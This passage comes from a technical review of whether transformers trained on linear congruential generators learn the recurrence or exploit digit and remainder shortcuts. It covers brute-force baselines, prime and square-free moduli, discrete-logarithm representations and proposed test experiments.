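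Bouillaguet and colleagues cite a method by Joux and Stern for truncated LCGs whose modulus and multiplier are both unknown. Knuth's earlier attack needed only the modulus, which had to be a power of two. Tao and Barkeshli's claim that current classical attacks require both parameters is therefore too broad for truncated LCGs. Knuth's method doesn't cover their one-bit experiment, because it requires at least two visible bits. But that experiment has only 45 unknown bits, so an exhaustive search of about 35 trillion combinations would be feasible.

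The claim may be literally true of published attacks on PCGs with a secret multiplier, but the moduli in these experiments are small enough for a simple search. Bouillaguet and colleagues mention a baseline that guesses the top halves of two consecutive states. Each top half contains the control bits that set the rotation, so undoing the rotation and the XOR gives the lower half. The two complete states and the known multiplier then determine the increment. At m = 2^128 this takes 2^128 attempts, which is infeasible.

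The baseline also works when the multiplier is secret if a third top half is guessed. Three complete states give a and c by the same algebra as for plain LCGs. Each top half has √m possible values, so the search takes m^(3/2) guesses, which is 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, at m = 2^22. A program that tested 100 million guesses per second would finish in under 90 seconds, and eight outputs would rule out almost every wrong guess. The network needs about 1024 outputs at this modulus and still makes mistakes.

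Tao and Barkeshli compare their networks with a slower search, which tries every multiplier, every increment and every half-state consistent with the first output. They estimate that this search takes 3.75·m^2.5 operations, or about 1.4·10^17 at m = 2^22. By their formula, one pass of the network over 1024 outputs takes about 6·10^10 operations, fewer by a factor of more than two million. The three-state search, at about 30 operations per guess, takes only about four times as many operations as the network.

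That comparison also leaves out training. The same formula gives about 1.2·10^19 operations for the final training run at modulus 2^22, roughly 90 times as many as the slow search needs for one generator. The trained network works for any multiplier and increment at that modulus, so training it could save computation overall for someone who had to predict very many generators of the same type.

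## Whether the digit strategy extends to other modular recurrences

The tests on plain and scrambled generators used only underlying LCGs with full period, so the low digits of the state repeated early, even when the output hid them. Tao and colleagues ask whether transformers learn "the underlying generating algorithm or merely detect shortcuts and spurious patterns". The digit patterns follow exactly from the recurrence, so they are not spurious. But they depend on the modulus, and some moduli produce no useful digit patterns.

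### Moduli that the tests leave out

As explained earlier, a full-period sequence with a *square-free* modulus (a prime or a product of distinct primes) only counts upwards by c, so the tests provide very little evidence about such moduli. About 61% of whole numbers are square-free. Every test modulus that Tao and colleagues name has a repeated prime factor, and Tao and Barkeshli used only powers of two.

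The training data were broader. More than half of the training moduli in the unseen-modulus task were probably square-free, and nearly all the sequences with those moduli had a ≠ 1. The closest thing to a test on these sequences is a training curve, in which accuracy on long-period training sequences rose together with accuracy on the test moduli. Many of those long-period sequences must have had a modulus with a large prime factor, but the researchers did not split them by modulus, and a network can memorize sequences that it sees many times. Scoring the existing networks on new sequences with held-out prime moduli would need no further training.

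Square-free moduli are not all difficult. With m = 2310 = 2·3·5·7·11, the remainder modulo each prime follows its own small LCG, and all five remainders start to repeat within the first dozen numbers. Digit copying becomes difficult when a prime factor is larger than the context length. With m = 2038 = 2·1019, for example, the remainder mod 1019 can take 1019 steps to repeat.

### A generator without early repeats

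A *multiplicative generator* is an LCG with c = 0. A well-known example has the prime modulus m = 2^31 − 1 = 2,147,483,647 and a = 16,807:

x(t+1) = 16,807·x(t) mod (2^31 − 1).

The seed must be nonzero because 0 maps to itself. The sequence then visits every number from 1 to m − 1 before it repeats. Its period is only one short of the maximum, but the generator does not meet the Hull-Dobell theorem's conditions for a full period.

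Because the modulus is prime, this generator contains no smaller one, and even the last bit is irregular. From the seed 1, the sequence continues 16,807, then 282,475,249, then 1,622,650,073. The last of these comes from multiplying 282,475,249 by 16,807 and subtracting the modulus 2210 times. Since the modulus is odd, each subtraction flips the last bit. The last bit therefore depends on the number of subtractions, and so on the leading digits of the previous number, as the fourth-lowest bit does at m = 1800.

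A smaller case can be checked by hand. With m = 17, a = 3 and seed 1, the sequence is

1, 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11, 16, 14, 8, 7, 4, 12, 2, 6.

Its last bit takes all 16 steps to repeat, compared with two steps in the example with m = 16.

Repeated subtractions, or wraps around the modulus, also make simpler tasks harder to learn. Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, trained transformers to add a list of numbers and take the remainder after division by q. They attribute the difficulty to wrapping, since ordinary addition is easy to learn. In some of the training examples, they replaced q with a multiple of it, so that the sum wrapped less often. With 64 numbers and q = 974,269, 97.0% of the answers then fell within a 5% tolerance, compared with 9.5% for an earlier method trained on the same number of examples. This tolerance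 doesn't apply to predicting a generator, where only the exact number counts as correct.

### What other sequence experiments cover

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a transformer on multiplicative generators with a prime modulus and tests it on new multipliers. Nor does anyone appear to have published one on recurrences that use two or more earlier terms, where the network has to infer the coefficients from the context.

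Two experiments come close to testing whether the digit strategy extends to other modular recurrences. In one, the networks of Chen, Liu and colleagues, discussed earlier, learned recurrences that compute each number from the previous three, mod 127. Because 127 is prime, these recurrences have no digit cycles, so a transformer can evidently learn a modular recurrence without them. However, each sequence followed a rule that the network had already learned in training.

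Li and Zeng used the Mersenne Twister, which combines parts of three earlier numbers bit by bit. Their networks reproduced its output almost perfectly, but accuracy was measured on the training data. The sequences in their 8-bit experiment were 256 numbers long, while the recurrence in this version of the Mersenne Twister spans 624. No number in such a sequence can therefore be computed from the ones before it, and a network can only score highly by memorizing. Their separate prediction test measured whether a network trained on one stream of numbers could continue it, so it didn't involve a new generator either.

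### Multiplication by adding logarithms

With a prime modulus, the regular pattern is in the exponents. Each number in the sequence for m = 17 is a power of 3 mod 17, and the exponent goes up by one at every step. This exponent is the number's *discrete logarithm*. For instance, the logarithm of 10 is 3, because 3³ = 27 leaves remainder 10. Multiplying two numbers mod 17 adds their logarithms mod 16.

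*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) found evidence that a transformer can learn this representation. A one-layer network learned to multiply two numbers from 1 to 112 mod 113, training on 30% of the 12,544 pairs. It memorized these pairs after about 500 passes through the data, then suddenly generalized to the rest between passes 9,000 and 14,000, reaching 100% accuracy.

Earlier researchers had looked for waves in the embeddings of such networks with the numbers in their usual order and found every frequency present. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by discrete logarithm instead, four of the 56 possible frequencies stood out. One of them alternates, which separates the numbers with even logarithms from those with odd ones. In the MLP block, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. Nguyen concludes that the network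 turns multiplication into addition of angles on a circle. The same pattern appeared for ten primes from 59 to 113 and, at 113, in about 80% of runs with different random starts. These results are evidence of how the network arranges numbers, but without ablations they don't show that it needs the arrangement. A researcher who searches a network trained on prime moduli only for digits could mistake a regular representation for noise.

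*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to composite moduli, mainly 165 = 3·5·11. Multiplication mod 165 can lose information, because different numbers can give the same product when multiplied by 3. But numbers that have the same greatest common divisor with 165 form a class in which multiplication by any member can be undone. The paper's smaller example is the class 3, 6, 9 and 12 mod 15, where multiplying by 6 leaves every member unchanged. For instance, 6·12 = 72, which is 12 mod 15.

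There are eight such classes mod 165, and the embeddings of each occupy fewer dimensions than random sets of the same size. Within the correct class, waves like Nguyen's explained between 71% and 99% of the variation in the network's scores. The share was highest for a class with only two members and lowest for the 80 numbers that share no factor with 165. The comparison leaves out candidates from other classes, so it doesn't test how the network finds the right class. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as only correlational.

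Their analysis covers only square-free moduli, which the LCG tests leave out. When the modulus has a repeated prime factor, some classes no longer work this way. For example, 2^4 is 0 mod 16, and multiplying further always gives 0. The two lines of work therefore complement each other but share no moduli, except in the trivial case a = 1.

Both multiplication tasks are also easier than sequence prediction in that the network receives both numbers it has to multiply, instead of having to infer the multiplier's effect from a sequence. In Nguyen's experiment, each number also appeared as the first factor in about 34 training pairs, so no multiplier was new at test time.

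For a multiplicative generator with a fixed prime modulus, logarithms would make the inference simple. They rise by the same amount at every step, so the next logarithm is twice the latest minus the one before, or

x(t+1) = x(t)²/x(t−1) mod m.

In the example with m = 17, the number after 9 and 10 is 10²/9, which is 13 modulo 17. A network with a learned table of logarithms could therefore predict from the third number on without computing a separately. If c is not zero, it would first have to subtract neighbouring numbers, because only the differences are multiplied by a constant factor at each step.

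This method would not carry over to a new prime. A number's remainder mod 3 is useful for every modulus that is a multiple of 3, but logarithms change with the modulus. For example, the logarithm of 4 to base 3 is 12 when the modulus is 17 and 4 when it is 7. A network would need a new table for each prime, and the table for 2^31 − 1 would have more than two billion entries.

### Supplying remainders as input

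A designer can give a network the remainders instead of leaving it to discover them. Nakasho (2026) did this in *IntSeqBERT* for 274,705 sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which includes the Fibonacci numbers and the factorials. The network receives each term's approximate size, its sign, and its remainders after division by every number from 2 to 101. It learns to predict these features for hidden terms, and a separate program combines the predictions into a whole number.

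Nakasho compared this network with one that receives only size and sign, and with one that uses a token for each number from 0 to 19,999. The table gives the results for the largest version of each.

| Input | Average accuracy on the 100 remainders | Odd or even correct | Exact next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, sign and remainders | 50.4% | 85.7% | 19.1% |
| Size and sign only | 35.2% | 72.1% | 11.8% |
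| One token per number | 45.9% | 81.4% | 2.6% |

Nakasho emphasizes the sevenfold gain in exact predictions over the token network. Much of that gain has little to do with remainders, because the token network uses the same "unknown" token for every negative number and every number from 20,000 up. The network with only size and sign is the better comparison, and adding remainders to it raised exact predictions from 11.8% to 19.1%. The token network was still much better at remainders than the network with only size and sign, and it seems to have learned some of them from labels alone, as the LCG networks did. All the results come from one random seed, and Nakasho did not test digit tokens, the format that Tao and colleagues used for large moduli.

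Remainders help predict the result of a rule that adds and multiplies ordinary whole numbers, because the remainder of the result depends only on the remainders of the inputs. This is no longer true once the result is taken mod 2^31 − 1, as the last bit of the 16,807 generator showed. Supplying these remainders would therefore do little to help a model predict that generator's output.

### Two readings of the LCG results

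The networks in the LCG experiments may have learned the recurrence, inferring from the context what the multiplier and increment do and then applying it. This would explain their success with new constants and their perfect score at m = 2^32. It would not explain why accuracy rises at powers of two, or why the networks need more context as the modulus grows, since exact algebra would not need more.

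The other interpretation is that the transformers have learned regularities shared by one family of recurrences. This explains the steps, the growing context, the advantage of a number base that divides the modulus, and the heads tied to particular primes. It can also explain how they predict the high bits, because difference rules predict those bits without using a or c. But there is no demonstration that the transformers compute any such rule.

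Prime moduli could distinguish the two, because difference rules are much weaker when the modulus is prime. When c = 0, a fixed rule that uses terms at most d places back can hold for at most d multipliers, since the multiplier must satisfy an equation of degree d modulo a prime. By contrast, at m = 2048, a rule that uses terms up to seven places back holds for all 512 full-period multipliers.

Comparing the primes 2017 and 2039, both close to 2048, would be a useful test. For 2017, the discrete logarithms of the terms run mod 2016 = 32·9·7, so their remainders mod 32, 9 and 7 repeat early and a network could copy them. For 2039, they run mod 2038 = 2·1019, so only the remainder mod 2 repeats early. The table shows the position from which each method would be exact, with c = 0 for the primes and only multipliers that give the longest possible period.

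| Method, modulus known | 2048 | 2017 | 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the number's own digits | 2048 | 2016 | 2038 |
| One fixed rule for all multipliers | 7 | 576 | 1018 |
| Copying remainders of the logarithm | not applicable | 32 | 1019 |
| Exact algebra | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose someone trained a separate network on each modulus, with a context of 256 numbers, and tested it on held-out multipliers. High accuracy at 2039 would count against the view that these networks learn only shared regularities, because none of the regularities in the table is complete within the context. The network would have to use something specific to the multiplier. That could still be a table of logarithms for one prime, so the next test would use a prime the network had never seen.

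Failure at 2039 would count against the view that transformers learn the recurrence, but only if the same training worked at another modulus, since these networks can also fail because of optimization problems. Success at 2017 would be a good control. A network that learned 2017 but repeatedly failed at 2039 would probably be relying on short cycles in the logarithms, which would be the digit strategy in another representation. Tao and colleagues suggest training on "general classes of arithmetic sequences" as future work, and sequences with prime moduli would be a natural place to start.
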